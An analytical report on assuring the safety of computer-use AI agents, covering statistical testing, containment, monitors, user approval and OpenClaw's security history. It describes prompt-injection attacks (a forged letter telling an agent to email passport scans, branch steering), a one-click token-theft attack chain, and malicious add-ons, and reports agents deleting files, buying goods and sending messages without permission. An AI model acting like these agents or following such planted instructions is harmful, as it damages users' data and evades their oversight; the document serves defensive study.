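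*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Clean tests at first increase the assessor's confidence, but enough of them eventually reduce it if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and suspects that successes and failures tend to come in clusters. A very long run of successes could mean that the tests are too easy or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is missing failures. If a vendor reported ten million flawless runs by an agent that often misreads screenshots, an engineer should probably check the oracle first.

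Salako and Zhao find that this decline doesn't occur if the software is simple enough that it might have no faults. Even then, confidence can level off below the required figure. By their formula, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the software is perfect, and 10% confidence that its results cluster, can't get beyond about 87.5% through clean tests alone. This could apply to a short piece of code in the harness, but surely not to a language model.

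Representative testing also requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Nobody has one for family folders, which are private and vary widely. A vendor could generate artificial folders but might leave out the junctions that have led agents to delete live files. If one real folder in 500 contained such a junction and the agent always mishandled it, the agent could pass 3 million tests on artificial folders and still fail an average of once in every 500 real runs.

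Test results also apply directly only to the version tested. A vendor that releases a new model every month would need about 340 computers running continuously to complete 3 million runs before the next release. Earlier evidence can help, but only if the assessor is very sure that the update made nothing worse. In the car example, after 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure of this needs another 19 million miles. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor lacks direct evidence about the new version's design.

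The assumptions don't hold for attackers, who look for the rare inputs that cause failures. Finding no failures in a test on ordinary school letters therefore gives no useful bound on how often prompt injection would cause them.

### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems by sampling. They argue that benchmark scores are inadequate for certification, citing research in which small changes in wording or formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

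Under one proposal, a public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. The proposal compares this to choosing a speed limit, which reflects how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA would then check whether the system stays within the acceptable failure probability.

RoMA works with neural networks that sort inputs into categories. Given a picture of a pedestrian, it generates many slightly altered copies and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong category. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration would push a wrong category's score above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures,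 averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if this upper bound is within the authority's limit.

RoMA is meant to avoid the rule of three by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the tester knows the shape of the distribution, a modest sample is enough to estimate the chance of a score more extreme than any in the sample. But if extreme scores are more common than the curve predicts, the certificate understates the risk. On small networks, RoMA's results differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. That is reassuring for common failures, but an error far smaller than 1% could still hide a failure rate thousands of times higher than one in a billion.

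Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to rare failures. It requires about 2.3/t² pictures to get a margin of t with 99% confidence. For a failure-rate limit of one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million pictures a second. Even for a limit of one in 1,000, it requires 2.3 million pictures, whereas a pass-or-fail test with no failures would need about 4,600. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative.

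They illustrate the proposal with an automatic emergency braking system that has a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. The developer divides the risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weights each by how often the car encounters it:

total risk ≈ Σ (frequency of condition) × (failure probability in that condition)

gRoMA then tests altered versions of pictures in which the network correctly recognised a pedestrian. This leaves out any pedestrian that the network missed in the original picture, which seems a serious omission for a braking system. The example explains the procedure but includes no measurements from a real car, and Levy and Perl leave full validation to future work.

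Weighting would be useful for agents. A vendor could deliberately test hundreds of folders with junctions, then multiply the failure rate by the frequency of such folders, which it would still need to find out.

The normal distribution fits language models less well. When researchers replaced random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%. But the formal guarantee doesn't hold when the scores fail that check, so the system can't receive a certificate.

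Levy and Perl suggest limiting the certificate to changes that produce a normal distribution, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, even though hurried parents often make them. The method also excludes deliberate attacks because it treats changes as random, following aviation's approach to faults.

### From one picture to a whole run

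RoMA would be hard to extend to a computer-use agent. It needs a fixed list of categories with one correct answer for each input, but many sequences of actions could tidy the folder acceptably. The agent's earlier actions also determine what it sees next.

Certifying each step separately would require extremely low failure rates. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls per run on OSWorld 2.0. To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million for a run of that length, an assessor would need to show that calls fail no more than about three times in a billion. Certifying steps separately could also miss some harms, because they come from a combination of steps that each look correct.

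An assessor could instead treat the whole run as one test and record whether every original file survived. This works for any agent, but yes-or-no results can't be fitted to a bell curve, so the assessor has to count failures and the rule of three applies again. Within a narrow operating envelope, a claim of one failure in 1,000 runs is realistic. One in a million is possible for a large vendor that has representative folders and keeps the version fixed for long enough. Levy and Perl's first stage would still be valuable because it would require an authority to say publicly how many lost folders it considers acceptable.

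Stronger claims are more realistic for small parts of the system. If the harness's check for overwriting takes a millisecond, one computer can run it 3 million times in 50 minutes. An engineer can also read the check's code.

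## Can protections outside the model carry the safety claim?

Engineers in regulated industries often put a simpler component around a complicated one so that they don't have to prove the complicated one is safe. They can specify and test the simpler component thoroughly, and they base the safety claim on it. The harness's check for overwriting files is a small example. Whether this works for a whole agent depends on how many possible harms such simple components can block.

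### Containing a component that nobody can verify

In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in a tank steady by adjusting pumps and heaters. A shutdown valve is a separate safety function under IEC 61508. It normally has its own sensor and logic, so it can still close when the control system causes the problem. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, an operator can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system, however well it has performed.

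Aircraft computers often run several programs at once. Partitioning gives each program its own memory and fixed periods of processor time, so a fault in a maintenance program can't overwrite the flight controls' data or slow them down. DO-178C requires the software that enforces the partitions to meet the level of the most critical program it protects. ISO 26262 has a similar idea called freedom from interference, meaning a failure in one element can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement. If a parking aid and the brakes share a chip, the developer has to examine their memory, timing and the messages between them.

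The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a fallback. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified one before the system reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. An aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying, but the fallback for an agent tidying a folder could be to stop and put everything back.

These arrangements change what an assessor needs to show. If the model proposes a harmful action in a fraction p of runs, and the protection misses a fraction q of those proposals, harm occurs in p × q of runs. Testing can't easily show that p is tiny, so the assessor can instead assume that the model always proposes something harmful (p = 1), so that the claim depends on q alone. The claim then still holds if the model changes, as long as the protection stays the same and q holds for anything the new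 model might propose.

### The same ideas on a home computer

| Protection | Closest counterpart | What it can guarantee | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or virtual machine | Partitioning | The agent can't use files or sign-ins outside its own space | Anything the user shares with it |
| Folder-level permission | Freedom from interference | Files elsewhere don't change | Every file in the linked folder |
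| Spending limit | A mechanical limit on a drug pump | Losses stay below the limit | Bad purchases below the limit |
| Blocked action types | A separate safety function | The harness never performs that action itself | The same effect by another route |
| Snapshot and undo | The simplex fallback | The disk can return to an earlier state | Effects beyond the disk |

Spending limits are the simplest of these to verify. A $20 limit set with the card issuer would have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg order regardless of whether the agent thought it needed confirmation, though it would still have allowed a pointless $15 order.

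Blocking types of action is less dependable, because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness's rules covered its own file tools but not shell commands. Clicks are even harder to block, because their effect depends on what is on the screen. Rules that the operating system enforces on files and network connections are more dependable, because they apply to every command and click.

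A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the job, for example because it blocked a legitimate build or left important files exposed inside it. Most of that trouble comes from programming, where an agent needs tools and settings from all over the computer. Sorting a family's photographs requires one folder and no build tools, so a tight sandbox should cause much less trouble.

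Home operating systems are a weak point in the comparison with aircraft. Nobody developed Windows or macOS to DO-178C Level A, and both need regular security fixes. A virtual machine on a laptop therefore supports a weaker safety claim than an avionics partition does. It is still a better basis for that claim than the model's good behaviour, because its rules don't depend on how the agent interprets a letter.

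### Which hazards a snapshot removes

A snapshot preserves a disk's contents as they were at one moment. The table assumes that the harness takes a snapshot of the computer's main disk before each run, and that the agent has no permission to delete it.

| Hazard in the Family folder | With the snapshot |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes or overwrites a photograph | Reversible, if somebody notices before the snapshot expires |
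| A format conversion removes dates and locations | Reversible, on the same condition |
| A birth certificate ends up in the wrong place | The old location is recoverable |
| The agent follows a link to another disk | Remains, unless the snapshot covers that disk |
| The agent deletes a cloud placeholder | Remains, because the snapshot contains only the stub |
| The agent copies half the pictures from a phone and reports success | Remains, because the missing pictures were never on the disk |
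| A passport scan goes to an outsider | Remains |
| The agent sends a message or buys something | Remains |

Restoring an entire disk can also erase work that the parent did while the agent was running, so the parent should restore individual files where possible.

The condition in the first two rows is a serious one, because a family may not notice for years that a photograph has been retouched. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that lets the user review an agent's changes before they reach the real files. The agent sees its edits as though they had been made, but the real files stay unchanged until the user accepts the edits, which the agent can't do itself.

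Claude Code attempted 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, such as running a formatter that also deleted documentation, while YoloFS listed the changed files after each command. In eight tasks the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but the originals were intact and a user could still have rejected the changes. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often users would reject such changes. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without reducing the success rate.

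For the Family folder, a short program could do the most important part of the review. Before the run, it would compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change. Afterwards, it would check that every hash still matched a file somewhere in the folder. If one didn't, the harness would keep the originals and notify the parent which picture was missing. Moving, renaming and removing exact duplicates would pass this check, but deleting a retouched picture or converting a photograph would fail it. The harness would also need a log of the old names, because renaming "Grandad 1962" to "IMG_0452" would pass the check but lose the description of the picture.

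Software cannot undo the disclosure of a passport number, so protection has to act before the agent reads or sends the file. YoloFS prompts the user when a command tries to open a file in a protected location, and denies access if nobody answers. Blocking outbound network traffic also helps, but if the agent uses a remote model, the block has to allow traffic to that model. When such an agent opens a passport scan, the contents go to the model's developer. A parent who objects to that must keep the passports out of the agent's reach or use a local model.

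### Keeping instructions apart from content

CaMeL, a design for agents that use text-based tools, guards against prompt injection by separating the user's request from the material the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that use a screen, which is harder because such agents normally look at the screen before every action.

Their version works in four steps:

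1. A planning model receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for situations that might arise.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from the screen, a second, quarantined model looks and returns a description or a set of coordinates.
3. Another call to a language model, with fixed wording, compares the description with what the planner expected and returns true or false.
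4. The interpreter follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer, and only then clicks or types.

For the Family folder, the program could open each file, have the quarantined model classify it as photographs, school, tax, identity or unsorted, and move it to the matching subfolder. The forged letter contains an instruction to email the passport scans, but the program has no step that sends email, and nothing in the letter can add one. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the letter is, provided the interpreter works correctly and the planner is isolated.

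The letter can still affect the quarantined model's answers. At worst it is wrongly filed under "identity", unless the planner has written a more dangerous branch, such as one that deletes anything that looks like junk. Foerster and colleagues call such attacks branch steering. They tried two defences, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and one that asked an independent model, and found attacks that defeated each. The planner can limit the damage by leaving out irreversible branches and sending doubtful files to "unsorted".

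The design makes the agent less capable. Because the planner can't see the screen before it writes a program, its programs for screen tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the protection, and a task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. On a single attempt, the protected agent completed 28.4% of them. An unprotected agent would also fail some of these tasks the second time, so the true loss is somewhat smaller than these results suggest.

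The reported 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, has a similar problem, because it seems to compare three attempts with one. With one attempt, the model's overall score would fall from 24.4% to about 22%, which is a small loss but from a low starting point. Folder sorting may suit the design better than these benchmark tasks, since the same few steps apply to every file.

### Does asking the user work?

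User confirmation is the most familiar protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator: confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refusal of some high-risk tasks. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

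According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic also commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may be more careful with their own photographs,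 but they would have to be much more careful for the prompt to work as a safety function.

In IEC 61508 terms, these testers failed on 86% of demands and the classifier failed on 11%, while even SIL 1, the least strict level, allows no more than 10%. Using both would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

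Better approval prompts improve users' decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but completed a forbidden series of actions. For example, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions.

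| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The researchers acknowledge that the gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Even with the best interface, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at home. Answering forty prompts at 33 seconds each would take the parent 22 minutes, perhaps longer than sorting part of the folder by hand.

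People do worse when an attacker has compromised the agent they are relying on. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts were often more susceptible, and security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. In a small preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe paying less attention but often didn't recognise it at the time.

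Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. However, the Singapore report cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting helps only if it stops the agent in time, which it didn't in the case of Summer Yue's emails.

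Medical-device makers have to treat such failures as a design problem. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for these devices, puts safe design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. The FDA's guidance on human factors calls for testing critical tasks in realistic conditions with representative users, generally at least 15 from each distinct group. If people in such a test behaved like Anthropic's testers, about 13 of the 15 would approve the dangerous command. The maker would need to find out why the errors happened and whether a different design could prevent them, and couldn't simply blame careless users.

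For the Family folder, this favours asking the user one question rather than forty. The harness could let the agent move files freely, then ask only about losses that the hash check had found, by showing the pictures under a message such as "These 14 pictures will no longer exist anywhere". Approving the agent's plan beforehand is not a substitute for this question. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command.

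### What operating systems and browsers provide

Microsoft has been adding agent-specific protections to Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving an agent its own account so that the system can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* adds that the agent works in a separate Windows session, which is lighter than a full virtual machine. Maruccia's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* lists the personal folders an agent may use as Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, an agent must ask before opening these folders unless the user has granted permanent permission.

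Microsoft introduced these features as an experimental preview. In April 2026, it was testing agents on the taskbar as an optional feature, off by default, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026). It has also announced *Microsoft Execution Containers*, which use policies to contain agents that work across files, networks and applications.

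On a Mac, an agent mostly depends on permissions that Apple designed for ordinary apps. An app needs the user's permission to record the screen, control other apps, and open protected locations such as Desktop and Documents. It may be able to open a Family folder kept elsewhere without a prompt. Time Machine can keep local snapshots for about a day, which would cover a loss the parent noticed the same evening.

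Android isolates apps more strictly, so one app normally can't read another's private files. An agent with accessibility permission can get around much of that isolation, because it can read the screen and press buttons in other apps.

Browsers keep websites' data apart, but an agent that works across several signed-in sites can carry information between them. In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome in which a second model reviews each proposed action without seeing the page's content, and the browser limits which sites the agent can read or act on. The design resembles the separation in CaMeL, although the agent still sees page content as it plans.

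Most of these features control what an agent can access. They do less to limit what happens inside a folder the user has shared, such as the one containing the family's photographs.

### Can a monitor work without understanding intent?

Critics of this approach can argue that a monitor can't determine from a command what the user wants. The same command to delete a blurred photograph might do what a parent hoped for or destroy the last picture of a grandparent. Limits tight enough to prevent every unwanted deletion also prevent the wanted ones, which makes the agent much less useful.

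Showing a model more of the situation doesn't reliably prevent harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which an action was harmful because of a fact on another screen. In one set of tests, a DeepSeek model reached the page with that fact in every run but went on to complete the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

A separate model that only reviews actions may do better. Anthropic's classifier checks whether an action fits the user's request, and in October 2026 the company announced that the classifier would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. However, the test repeated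 72 scenarios ten times each, so if the repeats add no information, the limit is about 4%. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model. In another outside test, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after improvements. These results are good, but the reviewer is a complex model, so it lacks the simplicity that justifies trusting a shutdown valve.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor depends less on judgement. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, and treats the new file as containing everything in them. If the parent has said that passport details must not leave the computer, a document called "summary" that the agent made from a passport scan can't leave either. The monitor also blocks an action when its records are incomplete. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and reduced the harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3%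 to 5.0%. However, a harmless document also inherits the restriction if the agent consulted a passport while writing it.

The better answer to the critics is to make safety claims that don't depend on intent. A harness can ensure that the contents of every original file still exist, or that data leaves the computer only to go to the model's developer, without needing a definition of a tidy folder. The hash check would have preserved the photographs that Claude Cowork deleted, regardless of what the user had approved or whether the agent had identified the folder's contents correctly.

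How much these rules reduce the agent's usefulness depends on the job. For the Family folder, the parent would have to delete the blurred pictures personally, which seems a fair exchange. The agent could still misfile the birth certificate under "school" without any of these checks catching it. An agent that files a tax return can't operate under the same rules, because it has to send private information to someone else. A harness could let it send that information only to the tax authority, but a simple check can't establish that the figures are right.

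## What happens to the evidence when the user controls the installation?

A parent who runs an open-source agent can replace it in a minute with a version from a stranger's website, whereas an airline can't do this with its flight control software. The parent can also switch off the hash check that protects the photographs, perhaps because it kept interrupting. Evidence that the check works then no longer shows that the photographs are protected.

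### What regulated assurance presumes

User control of the installation weakens six things that regulated industries rely on: an accountable maker, a controlled configuration, a defined environment, trained operators, maintenance, and reports from the field.

In aviation and medicine, one company is responsible for the finished product, including the parts it bought. When someone connects an open-source harness to a company's model and installs a stranger's add-on, no company is responsible for the resulting product. OpenClaw began in 2025 as a project by developer Peter Steinberger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that a researcher who found 386 malicious add-ons contacted the team several times, and that Steinberger told him he was too busy to address the problem. OpenClaw has since published targets for its response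 to security flaws, including a fix within seven days for critical ones. These targets cover the project's own software and marketplace, but nobody has promised to fix a particular user's combination of parts.

Regulated makers also record the configuration they tested and approve each change. At home, the user can change the configuration without keeping a record, and the agent may be able to change it too. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw that let a manipulated model save unsafe settings, including some that governed which commands it could run. The developers had maintained a list of protected settings by hand, and it missed some that were added as the software grew. They now list the few settings an agent may change and block the rest, so new settings are protected by default.

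The environment is just as hard to specify in advance. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but users can expose it to the internet. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study of OpenClaw security reports, quotes one that mentions more than 900 exposed installations.

Pilots and nurses train on their equipment, but a parent using a consumer agent may never open its settings. OpenClaw has a command that audits an installation's security, but the user has to know about it, run it in a terminal and understand the findings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) puts insecure defaults and excessive privileges first among its seven core risks.

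Maintenance also depends on the user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May. A user who skipped updates for a month could easily miss a hundred fixes.

A vendor that runs a remote service can see failures across all its customers. OpenClaw keeps its session records on the user's disk, so the developers learn about a failure only if somebody reports it. In the study of security reports, access problems such as weak sign-in and excessive permissions made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, unwanted exposure 18.4%, injection 16.7%, and unsafe execution 11.7%. These shares help the developers decide what to fix first, but as with other incident reports, they don't give a failure rate. One user complained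 that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. An engineer would need to know the model, version, settings and add-ons to reproduce this.

### How configurations multiply

An agent that supports five models, four harness versions, three permission modes and two operating systems has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 possible configurations. Ten optional add-ons, each on or off, multiply this by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a total of 122,880.

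By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 clean runs to show that one configuration loses a file in no more than one run in 1,000. Repeating this for every configuration would take about 369 million runs, or roughly 3,500 years on one computer at five minutes per run.

Engineers often reduce such numbers by testing pairs of settings, since many software faults appear when just two settings coincide. The tester needs at least 20 configurations here, because each of the five models has to run with each of the four harness versions, but a well-chosen set wouldn't need many more. This method is good at finding incompatibilities, but it could miss a fault that requires three particular add-ons, and a few runs of each configuration reveal little about rare failures. A user who writes an eleventh add-on also creates configurations that no tester has listed.

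The total overstates the work in one respect, because many settings are irrelevant to a given claim. An add-on that fetches the weather forecast shouldn't affect whether the harness overwrites a photograph. But a tester can rely on that only as far as the software keeps the add-on separate from the harness.

### Which evidence carries over

| Evidence | Carries over if | Needs repeating if |
|---|---|---|
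| Tests of the code that refuses to overwrite a file | The code and type of filesystem are the same, and every file change goes through that code | The user enables a shell, or an add-on can alter the code |
| Tests of a folder restriction that the operating system enforces | The agent still runs under the restricted account | The user widens the restriction or moves the agent to another account |
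| A review of the source code | The installed version matches the reviewed one | Any relevant code changes |
| A model's success rate or resistance to prompt injection | The model, harness, permissions and tasks match the test | Any of them changes |
| A security scan of an add-on | The add-on is identical and downloads nothing later | Its author releases a new version |

The first row is hard to satisfy in OpenClaw because plugins run inside the same process as the program that controls the agent. OpenClaw tells users to treat plugins as trusted code. A badly written or malicious one could interfere with the function that checks file names. An aircraft computer would run the plugin and the checking function in separate partitions. A restriction enforced by the operating system comes closer to that separation, because a plugin can't remove it without breaking out of the agent's account.

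Related products also need their own tests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 205 attacks on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, of which 113 succeeded. Attempts to steal passwords and other credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time. A parent who runs the original OpenClaw with another model and fewer permissions can use these results to decide what to check, but not to estimate the risk at home.

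Marketplace checks have a similar limit. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software-engineering add-ons on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found that the marketplace's evaluations mainly cover prerequisites for safe reuse. They don't directly test whether an add-on works in a new setting. An add-on that renames files correctly in a programmer's project could still remove useful file names from a family's scanned letters.

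### How OpenClaw works and what it may do

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into five parts. The gateway is a continuously running program that receives messages from services such as WhatsApp and Telegram and assigns each one to a session. The runtime prepares the model's input and handles its output. Tools act on files, browsers and other services, and skills are add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code. Persistent sessions store earlier conversations and task records.

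When sessions persist, an agent's past use becomes part of its configuration. If the agent reads the forged school letter in January and keeps a summary of it, the letter's hidden instruction could influence a job in March.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. It treats the design as highly representative because companies often borrow from influential open-source projects or build directly on them.

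OpenClaw can run shell commands, read and write files, use the network and send messages. By default, it runs commands on the user's computer without asking. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as deliberate ("intentional UX"). The sandbox is optional, so a mistaken delete command in the Family folder would take effect at once by default.

The project's security programme page could easily mislead a parent, because it says that OpenClaw denies unlisted commands by default. The technical documentation from May, September and November 2026 describes the opposite, so the programme page is probably out of date. Other defaults have also changed. In May, *Exec approvals* listed a setting that let a command run when it needed a prompt but nobody could answer it. By July, OpenClaw blocked such commands unless the user had chosen otherwise. An assessor would have to find out which of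 these rules applied to the installed version.

The documentation also includes a much stricter starting configuration, which blocks both file tools and shell commands. An agent using it couldn't tidy the folder, so the parent would have to loosen it and choose an intermediate setting without any evidence about its safety.

OpenClaw's developers assume that attackers can manipulate the model, so they try to limit who can reach the agent and what it can touch. This is sensible, like the earlier cautious assumption that a model might propose anything, but it also affects what they count as a vulnerability. If the forged letter persuaded the agent to email the passport scans, and the agent already had permission to read and send them, the project would usually close a report of this without action. There may be no specific bug to fix, but the list of advisories then leaves out one of the most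 serious risks to the family.

### The February 2026 vulnerability

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's Control UI, the web page from which a user manages the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes an attack that required one click:

1. The user opens a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The Control UI accepts the address without checking it, connects automatically, and sends the token that proves the user's identity.
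3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the user's real gateway and change its sandbox and tool settings.
4. The attacker runs commands on the user's computer.

The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. GitLab lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. The developers had fixed it in version 2026.1.29 by the time NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) appeared on 1 February.

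The third step matters most for assurance. One stolen token could switch off both OpenClaw's sandbox and its command restrictions, although they looked like separate layers of protection. A separate shutdown valve avoids this kind of shared failure. If the agent had run under an operating-system account with no access to the Family folder, the token alone would not have exposed the photographs.

Researchers found another route into the gateway later that month. *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious website guessed the gateway's password through the user's browser. The gateway didn't limit password guesses from its own computer, and it approved the attacker as a trusted device without asking the user. OpenClaw released a fix in less than 24 hours.

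*ASTELD* (2026) argues that OpenClaw's problems are structural and that isolated patches can't fix them. It cites OpenClaw's trust in local connections, its unvetted marketplace, its plain-text storage of credentials, and its gateway, which is built as one large program. This seems partly right. By May, the gateway limited password guesses made through a browser, but it still automatically approved devices that connected directly from the same computer.

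Advisory counts are a poor basis for comparing OpenClaw with commercial agents. A coordinated audit produced 73 of the first 470 advisories, and outsiders could inspect OpenClaw's code. A closed product might have just as many flaws that nobody outside the company has found.

### Malicious add-ons

Early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Koi Security audited 2,857 of these skills and found that 12% were malicious (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*, 2026). Nearly all the malicious skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told Mac users to paste a script into the Terminal app. The script installed software that steals passwords and other data.

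A fake photo organiser could do the same to the parent. The harness's checks would not help, because the parent would be the one running the script.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators later traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills rank above genuine ones. Publishing cost them almost nothing, and ClawHub could not tell their accounts from those of honest newcomers.

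Other counts vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 (about 0.16%). *Context Matters* (2026) found that ClawHub's own scanners had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, while two other marketplaces had marked 23% and 6% of theirs. Suspicion is a much weaker standard than confirmed behaviour, and the studies covered different marketplaces and dates. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attackers republish the same skill under new names, and its own count of 76 includes such copies. None of these figures measures the chance that a user will install a malicious skill, which also depends on what people search for and download.

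ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with the malware service VirusTotal. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the process blocks skills it classes as malicious, labels suspicious ones, and rescans active skills daily. It can still miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers adapted by cloning skills and adding malicious code later. It reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. In November 2026, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported more malicious skills.

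An add-on can change after it is scanned, which is a reason to install a specific version and keep it. The scan then still applies, as long as the add-on doesn't download anything new when it runs.

### What the project has built so far

OpenClaw's published security roadmap separates finished work from plans and research, and describes some of the limits of each protection. The last row of the table comes from OpenClaw's security programme.

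| Protection | Status | Limit or remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| A shared library that keeps file operations inside a chosen folder | In use | Shell commands can bypass it |
| Network traffic sent through a filter that the user configures | In use | Some programs and types of connection can bypass it |
| Refusal to install ClawHub releases marked as malicious | In use | Add-ons from other places may escape the scans |
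| Detection of commands hidden inside other commands | In use for common shells | Wider support for Windows PowerShell is planned |
| Moving the agent's stored records from loose files to a database | Under way when the roadmap appeared | Approval settings had moved by November 2026 |
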